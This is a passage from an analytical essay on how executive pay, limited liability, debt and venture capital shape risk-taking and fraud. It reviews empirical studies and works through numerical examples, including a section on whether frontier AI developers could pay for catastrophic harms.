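The gamble is bad for shareholders, but it quadruples the value of the option to buy at $100. The option to buy at $20 is far "in the money", meaning that the share price is well above $20. It behaves like a share because a fall to $60 would cost its holder $40, the same as a shareholder would lose. Researchers therefore measure both delta, the change in the value of an executive's holdings when the share price moves by 1%, and vega, the change when the share price becomes more volatile.

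Boards still had reasons to grant options. Options offset the caution of executives who have most of their wealth in one firm, and until the mid-2000s firms typically left the cost of options out of their reported expenses. Options favour gambles even if the executive stays as long as the shareholders do. Paying her in shares instead removes that bias, but as Armour and colleagues point out, she can still sell them before a penalty arrives.

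### Pay and false accounts

The evidence that stock-based pay encourages accounting fraud looked strong in the mid-2000s. In *Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?*, Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson (2007) studied the wave of corrected accounts that followed the late-1990s stock-market bubble and found that misstatements were far more likely where the chief executive held very large amounts of in-the-money options. Misstatements were also more common at firms that were raising new capital or were constrained by loan conditions.

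In-the-money options do little to encourage gambling, so the result for them needs a different explanation. Perhaps executives with a fortune in such options hide bad news because they would lose much of it if the share price fell. *CEOs on the Edge* (2008) found more earnings manipulation where chief executives held more out-of-the-money options, as the gambling theory predicts, and where they owned fewer shares.

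In *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010) counted at least ten studies of executive pay and misreporting. Eight had found a link, but they disagreed about which kind of pay was responsible, even when they used similar data. Most had started with firms in trouble over their accounts and compared each with a firm of similar size in the same industry. But boards don't set pay at random. A fast-growing firm that outsiders find hard to monitor might pay its executives more in shares and also have more opportunity to misstate its profits. Share-based pay and misreporting would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.

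Armstrong and colleagues reversed the procedure. They predicted the strength of each chief executive's equity incentives from the characteristics of the firm and the person, paired executives with similar predicted incentives but different actual ones, and compared how often accounting irregularities occurred. In 4,559 pairs from 2001 to 2005, stronger incentives were not associated with more irregularities, and there was some evidence that they were associated with fewer. This kind of matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe. If boards give more shares to people they have good reason to trust, for example, the comparison would make shares look safer than they are.

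Two of the three researchers, Armstrong and Larcker, later offered a way to reconcile the results. In *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (2013), they and two coauthors argued that delta has two opposing effects. An executive with a high delta gains more from an inflated price but also loses more when it collapses, which may deter her if she dislikes risk. A high vega only makes her more willing to take that risk. When they looked at delta alone, an ordinary regression linked it to misreporting and a matched comparison did not, which reproduced the earlier disagreement. Vega was linked to misreporting under both methods, and once they accounted for it, delta no longer predicted misreporting. The result held when they compared each firm with itself over time, so lasting differences between firms don't explain it. But they also found more misreporting where options were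 further in the money, which fits Efendi's result better than it fits their own theory.

The risk of getting caught also matters. Jayaraman and Milbourn, in *CEO equity incentives and financial misreporting*, found that equity incentives were associated with misreporting only where auditors had little expertise in the firm's industry. Some of the link may also reflect whom firms hire as chief executive. Biggerstaff and Cicero report that corporate misbehaviour increased after firms hired outside chief executives whom the researchers had classed as "suspect".

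### Pay and harm to workers and neighbours

Several researchers have found a connection between chief executives' pay and broken safety rules, even though subordinates usually decide whether to break them and doing so raises the share price only by lowering costs. False accounts raise the share price directly, so they can be expected to tempt executives with shares and options.

In a study of environmental law breaches by about 1,500 of the largest American public companies between 1996 and 2006, Minor compared chief executives whose equity pay was all in options with those whose equity pay was all in shares. The odds of a breach were 42% to 65% higher with options, and government fines were nearly twice as large. A 10% chance of a breach with shares would become a chance of about 14% to 15% with options. Most firms use some of each, so the difference between two typical firms is smaller.

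*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2024) covers health, safety and labour violations at 1,916 American firms from 2000 to 2018. A rise of one standard deviation in the chief executive's vega, a fairly large difference between firms, was associated with 6.7% more violations and 5.5% higher penalties. The average firm had 0.406 violations a year, so this amounts to about one more violation every 37 years. The increase in penalties is roughly $8,000 a year. The firms where higher vega was associated with more violations had cut safety-related spending and increased employees' workloads.

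Chircop and colleagues also used a natural experiment. In 2005 a new American accounting rule made firms count stock options as an expense, and many then granted fewer of them. The rule had nothing to do with workplace safety, so if it led to fewer safety violations, the change in pay is the likely reason. Chircop and colleagues report that violations became fewer and less severe. I find this the most convincing causal evidence on pay and misconduct. It assumes that violations at the firms most affected by the rule would otherwise have followed the same trend as at other firms, and regulators and markets were changing in other ways at the time. Other researchers have used the same rule to study how riskily firms invest and borrow, with mixed results.

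*The link between executive remuneration incentives and regulatory noncompliance*, by Bouwmeester and Matthaei, reports a larger effect. It is based on a master's thesis and covers 25 years of American regulatory fines, with 6,150 yearly observations of 684 firms that had each paid at least one fine. Raising the share of executives' pay that comes from equity by 20%, for instance from 40% to 48%, was associated with 16.5% more fines. But the average share was already 84%, so a 20% increase from the average is impossible because it would take the share above 100%.

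The estimate also depends on how Bouwmeester and Matthaei control for time. They compare each firm with itself in other years, which removes permanent differences between firms but not trends that all firms share. Both the equity share of pay and the number of fines may have risen for unrelated reasons. When they controlled for effects common to all firms in each year, the coefficient dropped from 0.504 to 0.105, with a standard error of 0.211, so it could easily be zero. The dollar sensitivity of executives' wealth to the share price was still associated with more fines after the same adjustment. This suggests that the finding that only vega matters for false accounts may not apply to other kinds of misconduct.

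None of these studies shows that shareholders lose from the violations. Chircop and colleagues found that firms with many workplace violations were more profitable. If the profits exceed the eventual penalties, stock options may help owners get cautious executives to take risks that owners want but that harm workers. Pay would then align executives' interests with the owners', and the agency problem would be small.

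### What happens to managers who are caught

The executive who sold her shares for $24 million will be deterred only if she expects exposure to cost her more than $12 million. *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* (Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal, 2018) estimated the gains and costs for 499 executives at firms whose serious misreporting, proven or suspected, took place and came to light after 2003. The gains were bonuses, profits from selling shares and options, and the rise in value of the shares each executive kept. The costs were the later fall in value of those shares, fines, and lost earnings up to the age of 65, less pay from any new job. The average gain was $10.1 million and the average cost was $26.7 million, but 25.9% of the executives gained more than they lost.

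| How the case came to light | Executives | Share who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator | 37 | 2.7% |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 253 | 24.1% |
| Corrected accounts, with no SEC case or lawsuit | 209 | 32.1% |

The 2.7% figure represents one person. The other two groups include many people whom no court or regulator has found to have done anything wrong. Where a firm merely corrected its accounts, Amiram and colleagues assumed that its chief executive and finance chief were responsible. Courts had dismissed many of the lawsuits, and without those the share who came out ahead falls from 24.1% to 14%. The estimated gains are also on the high side, since they include each executive's whole bonus and all the profit on every sale of shares during the period. Amiram and colleagues also left out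 nine people under criminal investigation, who had the most to lose. Among executives proven to have committed fraud, I expect the share who came out ahead to be well below 26%.

In a companion to their study of what fraud costs firms, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) followed all 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for false accounts in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs, compared with only 39% of the executives in Amiram's sample. Twenty-eight percent faced criminal charges and penalties, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

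Most of the gap probably comes from which executives were counted, because only 37 of the 499 in Amiram and colleagues' sample had faced the SEC. They also stopped counting dismissals two years after exposure, while the enforcement actions took almost five years on average. Some experts believe prosecutors became more lenient after 2003, which could also explain part of the difference.

The chance of dismissal matters a great deal to an executive who has already sold her shares. In Amiram's sample, lost earnings before any new job averaged $9.3 million per executive, or about $24 million for each one who lost their job. If our chief executive faced the same loss and a 39% chance of dismissal, her expected penalty on exposure would be $9.3 million, below the $12 million needed to deter her. With a 93% chance, it would be about $22 million. These averages come from firms of very different sizes,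 so the comparison is rough, but it suggests she has much more to fear from a regulator than from angry investors.

A gamble that left someone worse off may still have looked attractive beforehand. The SEC charged the finance chief of OCZ Technology with accounting fraud. Amiram and colleagues estimate that he gained about $4.6 million while the company's results were inflated, and that exposure cost him about $7.6 million. If the chance of exposure had been one in three, his expected loss from it would have been about $2.5 million, which is less than he gained. Just over half of the executives in the sample would have expected to gain if the chance of exposure was 25%, and 78% would have if it was 5%.

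But most of these gains were on paper. The average executive made only about $1.5 million by selling shares and options, counting those with no recorded trades as having made nothing, and lost $18 million on the shares they kept. An executive who planned to cash out before the truth emerged would have sold far more. Many may have thought the truth would never emerge. In a survey cited by Amiram and colleagues, 60% of finance chiefs said that firms misreport because they expect to go undetected.

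## Limited liability and losses larger than the firm

A firm can't pay more than it owns, even if the authorities are certain to catch it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make him liable for $30,000, because either would take everything he has. Limited liability puts a company's owners in the same position.

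### The owners' condition

Suppose a project earns a gain G if all goes well. With probability p it instead causes an accident, which earns nothing and does harm H. The firm has wealth W, and the law makes it pay for as much of the harm as it can. Owners who care only about the average outcome accept the project when

(1 − p)G > p × min(H, W)

where min(H, W) is the smaller of the two amounts. A total-cost analysis uses the whole of H instead.

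Suppose a firm with $100 million in assets takes a risk that has a 90% chance of earning $20 million and a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $1 billion in harm. Limited liability caps the owners' loss at $100 million, so they have an expected gain of $18 million and an expected loss of $10 million, for a net gain of $8 million. When all the harm is counted, the expected loss is $100 million, for a net loss of $82 million. The $90 million difference is 10% of the $900 million that the victims could not collect.

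| Firm's wealth | Owners' expected result | Total for everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | +$13m | −$82m | $95m |
| $100m | +$8m | −$82m | $90m |
| $180m | 0 | −$82m | $82m |
| $500m | −$32m | −$82m | $50m |
| $1,000m | −$82m | −$82m | 0 |

The owners turn the project down once the firm has more than $180 million, although it would still be far too poor to compensate the victims. The project is bad enough to deter owners who would bear only a fifth of the harm. When the potential gain is larger, the firm must be much wealthier before its owners refuse. If the gain were $80 million, the total would still be minus $28 million, but the owners would accept the project if the firm had less than $720 million.

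Shavell's own formula differs slightly because his injurer keeps the gain even after an accident and also pays for precautions. He used it to separate two mistakes. First, an electricity company with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm, when it should not build one. Second, it may then spend too little on running the plant safely.

The same firm would also make the second mistake. Suppose a $15 million safeguard would remove the risk entirely, leaving the project worth $5 million to the owners and to society. The owners would skip the safeguard because they expect to make $8 million without it. They have even less reason to pay for measures that make an accident less severe. An emergency plan that cut the harm from $1 billion to $300 million would save society an expected $70 million but save the owners nothing, because either accident would bankrupt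 the firm.

A negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it was careless, gives poor firms a stronger incentive to take care than a rule that makes them pay for every accident. Suppose a cheaper safeguard halves the risk to 5% and satisfies the courts. If the firm has to pay for every accident, the safeguard raises the owners' expected result from $8 million to $14 million, so they will spend up to $6 million on it. Under a negligence rule, the safeguard also frees them from liability, so their expected result rises to $19 million and they will spend up to $11 million. But the project still goes ahead, and it leaves society at least $31 million worse off even with the safeguard.

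Owners have little reason to insure against losses larger than the firm can pay. Full cover for the $1 billion accident would cost $100 million at a fair price, and $90 million of that would pay for losses that otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell showed that risk-neutral injurers who can't pay for the harm they might cause never buy such cover voluntarily, which is one argument for making it compulsory.

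A firm can also deliberately reduce the assets available to victims. If our firm borrows $60 million against its assets and pays the money to its owners, the lender has first claim on those assets, leaving only $40 million for victims. Ignoring interest, the owners' expected result rises from $8 million to $14 million, entirely at the victims' expense. A parent company gets similar protection by putting a dangerous business into a subsidiary with few assets, unless a court makes the parent pay.

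The possibility of bankruptcy also gives a firm some reason to take more care. If an accident bankrupts the firm, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to the victims, so the firm in effect buys precautions at a discount. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that this discount matters little for rare catastrophes, since at a 1% risk it is only about 1% of the price. He also reports that studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence that firms with too few assets take too little care.

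### When lenders bear the loss

Jensen and Meckling described a similar temptation in firms that owe money. They asked why nobody lends $100 million to a business whose owner has put in $10,000. With so little to lose, the owner would look for investments with enormous payoffs, however unlikely they were to succeed. They compared him to someone playing poker with borrowed money who can lose only a very small stake of his own.

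Suppose a project costs $100 million. The owner puts in $10 million and borrows $90 million, interest-free for simplicity. Once he has the money, he can choose a safe version that returns $105 million or a risky one that is equally likely to return $140 million or $50 million.

| | Safe version | Risky version (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders receive | $90m | $70m |
| Owner receives | $15m | $25m |
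| Total | $105m | $95m |

The risky version destroys $10 million of value, but the owner gains $10 million because the lenders lose $20 million. Economists call this risk-shifting. The owner's stake works like a stock option with a fixed price of $90 million, so greater volatility makes it more valuable.

But lenders who expect the owner to choose the risky version will advance only $70 million for a promise of $90 million. The owner must then put in $30 million to receive an average of $25 million, so he loses $5 million, whereas the safe version would have earned him $5 million. He bears the whole $10 million of waste, and would therefore gain by paying up to $10 million to convince the lenders that he will choose the safe version. Jensen and Meckling used this to explain why borrowers accept restrictions on their dividends and further borrowing, and pay for independent audits.

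When a firm takes excessive risks at its lenders' expense, the lenders tend to charge a higher interest rate, which reduces the owners' gain. Accident victims can't protect themselves this way because, like DuPont's neighbours, they usually have no contract with the firm, so the owners keep what they gain at the victims' expense.

### Firms close to failure

When a firm has little wealth left, its owners have almost nothing to lose, so they may accept a bet they would have refused when the firm had more wealth. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

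Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million but has only $95 million in assets. If it doesn't gamble, the owners get nothing. If it makes a bet with a 20% chance of gaining $15 million and an 80% chance of losing $10 million, it loses $5 million on average. But the owners have a 20% chance of keeping $10 million, an expected gain of $2 million, while the depositors' expected loss grows by $7 million. Where the government insures deposits, the insurer bears that loss, so depositors have little reason to demand a higher interest rate from a reckless bank.

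New Century Financial Corporation, a large American lender to home buyers with poor credit, may be an example, and its lending is well documented. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar studied records of its individual loans in *The Risk-Shifting Hypothesis*. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2004, the loans New Century held as investments lost value. The company responded by issuing far more interest-only loans, on which borrowers at first repay none of the sum they owe. These loans were riskier than ordinary mortgages, and their returns depended more on house prices. A lender in trouble would want such loans because rising house prices might rescue it, while falling prices would ruin it even without them.

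The timing supports the gambling explanation but does not prove it. Higher interest rates may also have made borrowers more interested in loans with low early payments. Black (2015), a former regulator of savings institutions, rejects the gambling explanation altogether. He calls New Century an accounting fraud and says that investigators of failed savings institutions had already refuted the gambling metaphor in 1984. On his reading, the firm made the loans to report false profits rather than to save itself, and the main conflict would be between the executives and everybody else, including the shareholders. The shift after the 2004 shock is easier to explain as a gamble, though executives running a fraud might also have turned to riskier loans as its profits ran out.

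Even if New Century did gamble, most troubled banks apparently do not. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), in *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?*, found that distressed banks on average reduced both their risk and their leverage (their borrowing relative to their own capital). The study covered 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, periods that include the American savings and loan crisis and the global financial crisis. According to an earlier version, *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (2019), the banks slowed their lending, issued new shares, cut dividends and offered lower interest on deposits.

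These averages could hide a few banks that gambled heavily, and if those banks are large, they can do most of the damage. But the averages do rule out gambling as the usual response to distress. The banks cut their leverage by similar amounts in the two periods despite large differences in regulation, which suggests that strict supervision was not the main reason. Managers may have been protecting themselves. Jensen and Meckling observed that managers who would lose good jobs in a bankruptcy have a reason to avoid risks that could cause one, even when shareholders would profit from them.

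### Future profit as something to lose

The owners of a troubled bank may also want to keep its future profits, which banking economists call its charter value. A licence, a reputation and loyal customers may be worth a great deal even when the balance sheet looks bad.

Suppose the firm with $100 million also expects future profits worth $100 million today, and that an accident would destroy them. The owners' expected result from the original project falls from plus $8 million to

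18 − 10% × (100 + 100) = −$2 million

so they refuse it. The victims are no better off if the accident happens, because they can't collect profits that no longer exist. Future profit can therefore deter a firm from causing harm that it could never pay for.

Future profit discourages the gamble only if the firm can keep that profit by being careful. If the firm can win the $100 million only by going ahead with the project, the profit counts as a gain from the gamble. The owners then expect $98 million (90% of $120 million, minus $10 million), which makes the gamble far more attractive.

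The evidence that charter value restrains risk-taking is indirect. Ben-David and colleagues name it as one of several forces that could restrain distressed banks, along with regulation and managers' incentives. Their results are what one would expect if charter value mattered, but they don't separate its effect from those of the other forces. Results for banks are also weak evidence about young companies that have yet to earn the profits they hope for.

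### Could an AI developer pay for a catastrophe?

Whether frontier AI companies are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked whether they could pay $20 billion, about the most he thought commercial insurers could cover. In mid-2025 he found it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would fail to pay, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars.

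Trout thought that many of the start-ups plausibly could not pay a $20 billion bill. Much of their value lay in software, which is hard to sell to pay damages, and in staff, who could leave. OpenAI and Anthropic might raise the money from investors, unless the disaster frightened investors away. Trout was writing when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, and he warned that the start-ups' fortunes were volatile. A company whose value has since grown would find the bill easier to pay.

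But insurers' capacity is a poor guide to how much harm an AI system could do. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, uses past disasters to gauge the possible scale. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, and one estimate puts the cost of the Covid pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. He argues that AI could help someone release a worse virus and that no single company could pay for the damage. He proposes making the other AI firms cover what the responsible firm can't pay.

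We can see how much this matters by applying the owners' condition to a company that can earn some gain by accepting a 1% chance of a disaster. The 1% figure is arbitrary. The table assumes that the owners could lose the company's full value and that nobody else shares in the gain.

| Harm | Smallest gain that justifies the risk to society | Smallest gain that satisfies the owners of a $20bn company | Smallest gain that satisfies the owners of a $1tn company |
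|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $0.2bn | $0.2bn | $0.2bn |
| $125bn | $1.3bn | $0.2bn | $1.3bn |
| $16tn | $162bn | $0.2bn | $10bn |

Only the trillion-dollar company has the right incentive when the possible disaster is the size of Katrina. If the disaster were the size of the pandemic, even that company would accept the risk for about a sixteenth of the gain needed to justify it. Society could accept the risk for a smaller gain to the company if customers and the public also benefit from its product, but someone would have to show that those benefits were large enough.

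A high valuation may also make owners more cautious without helping victims. If a company is valued at $1 trillion mostly for its future profits, a catastrophe could wipe out nearly all of that value. The owners would bear that loss, but little would remain to compensate victims.

The table also assumes that courts would make the company pay. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that judges sometimes limit a company's liability when they consider the sum enormous or impossible to determine. Victims would also have to trace their losses to a particular developer, and a court might blame the person who misused the system instead. If a company's lawyers expect a court to award only a tenth of a $1 trillion harm, the company will plan for $100 billion, even if it could pay the full amount. The paper concludes that liability alone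 cannot make a company take enough care against harms larger than its value, and recommends safety rules that apply before any harm occurs.

Trout earlier argued that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem, but he came to doubt it. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. This is an intuition rather than evidence, and those sums are small beside a $16 trillion loss. His argument is more persuasive as a point about what the founders stand to win, because a cash reserve would matter little to someone who believes that the first company to build a sufficiently powerful AI will decide humanity's future.

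## Venture investors and founders who gain from extreme outcomes

A venture capital fund buys shares in dozens of young companies and expects most of them to fail. It can lose no more than it put into each one, while a single success may pay back many times that. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) cites data in which about 6% of venture investments produced about 60% of the returns, and the most successful funds had more failures than other funds. If a fund puts equal sums into twenty start-ups, loses everything on nineteen and gets sixty times its money back on the last, it triples its money.

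### Why the investor wants a bigger gamble

Suppose a start-up can choose between a cautious plan, which gives it a 50% chance of becoming worth $30 million, and a reckless plan, which gives it a 2% chance of becoming worth $1 billion. If either plan fails, the company is worth nothing. The reckless plan also does $10 million of expected harm to outsiders, for which the company never pays. Suppose for now that the investor owns the whole company.

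| | Cautious plan | Reckless plan |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's expected value | 50% of $30m = $15m | 2% of $1,000m = $20m |
| Expected harm to outsiders | 0 | $10m |
| Total | $15m | $10m |

The reckless plan earns the investor $5 million and costs society $5 million. An investor with fifty such start-ups can expect $1 billion if all are reckless and $750 million if all are cautious.

The reckless plan is still risky when spread across fifty start-ups, since there is a 36% chance that all of them fail. But the pension funds and universities that supply most of the money spread it over many funds and other assets. The people who run a venture fund usually keep 20% of its profits and share none of its losses, so their pay works like a stock option.

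The founder has only one company. If she owns a fifth of it, her shares are worth $3 million on average under the cautious plan and $4 million under the reckless one, but the reckless plan leaves her with nothing 98% of the time. Broughman and Wansley represent a founder's dislike of risk by taking the square root of each payoff, so $4 million is worth only twice as much to her as $1 million. On that scale, her stake is worth as much to her as a certain $1.5 million under the cautious plan, but only a certain $80,000 under the reckless one. She therefore refuses the reckless plan, even though it would raise the value of the investor's four-fifths from $12 million to $16 million.

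### What the founder gets in return

Broughman and Wansley argue that investors persuade founders to pursue high-risk strategies by making them unwritten promises. The investors will let a founder sell some of her shares early if the company grows, leave her in charge if it struggles, and help her if it fails, for example by finding her a new job or arranging a face-saving sale to a larger company. A contract can't easily spell out these promises, so investors have to earn a reputation for keeping them. The venture firm Founders Fund has announced that it will not replace founders.

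Early cash is enough to change the founder's mind in the example. Suppose the investor offers her $2 million for half her shares if she chooses the reckless plan, a fair price because those shares are worth that much on average. She then has $2 million for certain and a 2% chance of another $100 million, which together are worth as much to her as a certain $2.5 million on the square-root scale. She prefers this to the cautious plan, and the investor comes out $4 million ahead on average. The outsiders, who had no part in the bargain, bear the $10 million of harm.

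In Broughman and Wansley's own, more detailed example, a start-up raises the $20 million it needs in two equal rounds, and the founder chooses her strategy between them. The low-risk strategy is equally likely to make the company worth $12 million, $20 million, $25 million or $75 million, an average of $33 million. The high-risk strategy has a 50% chance of failing completely, a 25% chance of $50 million and a 25% chance of $150 million, an average of $50 million. If the investors hold ordinary shares, the founder chooses low risk. But venture investors nearly always buy preferred shares, which here entitle them to their $20 million before she receives anything. A modest success then earns her little, so she chooses high risk.

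The preferred shares push the founder into the gamble without compensating her for its danger, so she may turn the money down. She can take it from an investor who monitors her and may replace her, or from a "founder-friendly" one who leaves her alone. Monitoring and possible replacement add 10% to the company's value if the first stage goes badly. Both offers are worth about $14.7 million to her after allowing for risk and the pleasure of running her own company. The founder-friendly offer is worth $17.2 million if the investor also promises to buy $2 million of her shares at a fair price should the first stage go well.

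Broughman and Wansley chose these numbers to make the two kinds of investor nearly equally attractive to the founder. A founder who minded risk less, or whose company needed more supervision, would choose the investor who monitors. The example shows that investors can rationally give up control, but not how often they do so for this reason. Competition for promising start-ups could also lead them to give up control.

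Direct evidence of the bargain is scarce because investors give their advice in private. In one exchange that became public, the chief executive of Zenefits, a start-up that sold insurance, planned to hire 20 sales staff by the end of 2014, and a venture investor on his board told him to aim for 100. Zenefits knowingly let people without licences sell insurance until regulators in Washington state began an investigation. The exchange shows that the investor pressed the founder to grow faster, but not that the investor wanted anyone to break the law.

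### Large companies without public scrutiny

American law forbids both private and listed companies to lie to investors, but far fewer people can catch a private company that does. A private company has no daily share price, publishes much less about its finances and gives short sellers little to trade. Start-ups used to list on a stock exchange once they grew large, but by early 2023 more than 1,200 venture-backed companies worth over $1 billion each were still private.

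Theranos, a private company, misled investors, patients and doctors with false claims about its new blood-testing technology. When investors tried to sue as a group, the court held that they could not use a presumption that applies to listed shares. Courts presume that anyone who buys a listed share has relied on the company's public statements, because the market price reflects them. Theranos shares did not trade in an efficient market, so each investor had to prove that he had relied on the false claims. This requirement protects private companies from group suits.

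Investors in the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, including the prominent venture firm Sequoia, took no seats on its board. FTX mixed its customers' assets with its own, lacked basic financial controls and took billions of dollars from its customers. Directors appointed by the investors might also have been deceived, but they would have had the standing to demand proper accounts.

### What lawsuits reveal about venture fraud

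Theranos and FTX were extreme cases. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader sample, drawing on government enforcement records, court files and news reports from 2000 to 2023. It documents fraud allegations against 614 American venture-backed start-ups founded since 2000. The median company had raised $47 million by the time the alleged fraud came to light. In 102 cases, the suit was dismissed or withdrawn, or the allegation appeared only in the news. Many of the other defendants settled without admitting anything. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

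Of the start-ups that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% faced an allegation of fraud. If only a third of venture frauds are detected, as evidence from Arthur Andersen's collapse suggests for large listed firms, the true share of fraudulent start-ups would be about 5.6%. It could be higher, since private companies attract less scrutiny, or lower, since some of the accused did nothing wrong.

The share of these companies engaged in alleged fraud rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021. Over the same period, the rate fell among private companies owned by buyout funds and fell or stayed flat among listed firms, so stricter enforcement is an unlikely explanation. But some of the rise may come from the study's sample, which includes only start-ups founded since 2000, so none was more than three years old in 2003.

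To compare companies under similar scrutiny, Dyck and colleagues looked at newly listed firms. About 8.6% of the venture-backed firms faced a shareholder class action over events in their first two years on the market, compared with 3.4% of the others. After adjusting for industry, year, size and growth, the gap was 4.4 percentage points. The adjusted gap was just as large in 2002–2012 (4.5 points) as in 2013–2023 (4.3 points), when founders had more power, so the comparison gives little support to the idea that growing founder power caused it. Dyck and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the later period, but the earlier gap was not statistically significant only because there were fewer companies.

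### Does founder control cause fraud?

The main evidence on founder power comes from comparisons between start-ups. In an average year, about one start-up in 1,500 (0.067%) began an alleged fraud. Where founders controlled the board, the rate was 0.059 percentage points higher than at otherwise similar start-ups. Dyck and colleagues describe this as an 88% higher likelihood, measured against the average rate. Over ten years, this difference would add about 0.6 percentage points to a start-up's chance of an alleged fraud.

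The estimate falls to about 70% of the average without the dismissed suits and news allegations. Without the class actions, it falls to about 47% and is only weakly significant. Board information was missing for 72.5% of the yearly observations.

Dyck and colleagues call their results correlational. Founders tend to keep control when investors are competing for their company, and such companies may differ in other ways that matter for fraud. Founder control still predicted fraud when the researchers compared the same start-up across years. This is better evidence, but it can't rule out that founders who already planned to hide bad news kept outsiders off the board for that reason.

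Lawsuits may also be a biased measure of fraud. Investors who control the board can remove a dishonest founder quietly, while investors without control may have to go to court. Founder control would then lead to more lawsuits even without more fraud. Lawsuits could equally understate fraud at founder-friendly start-ups. Broughman and Wansley report that venture investors almost never sue founders, partly to protect their reputation with other founders, so much of the fraud at these start-ups may never reach a court.

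Other features of the start-ups point towards weak monitoring and option-like rewards:

- Each additional investor went with an 8.4% higher likelihood of fraud, perhaps because every investor left the monitoring to somebody else.
- Fraud was 22% less likely for every 10 percentage points more of the company that investors owned.
- Fraud was 15% more likely for every 10 percentage points more of the company's funding that came with a promise to pay investors more than their money back before the founders received anything.

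These features, together with founder control and the mix of investors, explained only 0.016% of the variation in fraud. That was 5.6 times as much as the founders' age, sex, education, experience and whether they had founded the company alone, which together explained 0.003%. Fraud is so rare that even a useful warning sign leaves most of the variation unexplained, and no investor could identify the dishonest founders from such features.

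### Hot markets and second chances

When investors have more money than good companies to put it in, they check founders less carefully and accept weaker terms. Dyck and colleagues measured how hot the market was by dividing the value of an industry's young companies by the money they had raised. Start-ups that raised their first venture money in a hotter market were more likely to face a fraud allegation later. A one-standard-deviation increase in this ratio raised the likelihood by 27%.

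An industry may be hot because it has exciting new technology, which could itself make fraud easier. Dyck and colleagues therefore looked for changes in the supply of money that had nothing to do with start-ups. They used the amounts raised over the previous three years by buyout funds, which mostly purchase established companies. Pension funds that put more money into buyouts also tend to put more into venture capital. With this method, they estimated that the same rise in market heat increased later fraud by 139%. The method works only if the buyout money affected fraud solely through the venture market, and the comparison rests on just seven broad industries, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. High prices may also tempt founders directly, by setting expectations that they can't meet honestly.

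Accused founders seem to suffer little in the venture market. Dyck and colleagues paired each one with a founder of similar age, education, industry and career history who had never faced an allegation. Over the next six years, the accused founded no fewer venture-backed companies than the others, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out a large drop. By contrast, Karpoff and colleagues found that nearly everyone whom American authorities held responsible for false accounts lost their job.

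The two groups are not equivalent, because many of the accused founders faced only a private lawsuit and few went to prison. Dyck and colleagues also did not match founders by how much money their companies had raised. If the accused had been more successful than their counterparts, they might have founded more companies if they had not been accused, and the comparison would hide that penalty. Even so, a founder who expects to raise money again after a scandal has less reason to avoid one.

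### What investors lose and society gains

Venture investors also lose from fraud. The victims included investors in 89% of the SEC cases in *Venture Fraud* and the general public in only 6.5%. Fraud was least common where venture investors controlled the board, as one would expect if they try to prevent it. These results count against any claim that investors want their founders to defraud them.

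But a fund's loss on any one fraud is limited. Suppose it puts $10 million into each start-up and 2% of them are worthless frauds. Preventing every fraud would save it an average of $200,000 per start-up, so it would not pay for audits costing $300,000 each. Patients who would otherwise receive false test results might gain far more from those audits than the fund would. Preventing fraud would also protect the fund's reputation, and Dyck and colleagues add that dishonest start-ups may crowd out the honest ones that would have produced the enormous returns. Both are reasons for a fund to spend more on monitoring, and there may be more fraud than even the investors want.

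When a start-up's conduct harms only outsiders, its investors have less reason to object. Uber defied local taxi rules and ended its first day on the stock market worth about $76 billion. Aereo, which let subscribers watch broadcast television online, lost a copyright case at the Supreme Court in June 2014 and was bankrupt by November. An investor who held shares in both would have made a large profit overall.

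Risky start-ups can also do a great deal of good. Broughman and Wansley point out that less than a quarter of one percent of new American businesses raise venture capital, yet such companies made up 47% of stock-market listings between 1995 and 2018. Amazon, Apple and Google all raised venture capital. A founder with her savings in one company may be too cautious for society's good, in which case an investor who persuades her to take more risk benefits society. In Broughman and Wansley's example, the high-risk strategy is worth $17 million more on average, so it is the better choice unless it adds more than $17 million in expected harm to outsiders.

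Customers' benefits could also justify the reckless plan in the first example. If success were worth more than $250 million to customers beyond what they paid, a 2% chance of it would add over $5 million to the plan's expected value, enough to match the cautious plan. But a start-up can often pursue an ambitious plan without putting outsiders at such risk. If $3 million of precautions removed the harm to outsiders, the billion-dollar plan would be worth $17 million in total, more than the cautious plan even without counting customers' benefits. The investor would still rather skip the precautions, because they would reduce his expected gain from $20 million to $17 million.

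## Speculative valuations that must be defended

Venture investors gamble on what a company might become. The stock market sometimes values a company as though that gamble had already succeeded, and its managers must then produce results they have no idea how to produce. In *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, Jensen (2004) blamed this predicament for the wave of American corporate scandals that began with Enron. He calls equity overvalued when only luck would let the firm earn enough to justify its share price.

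### From a high share price to fraud

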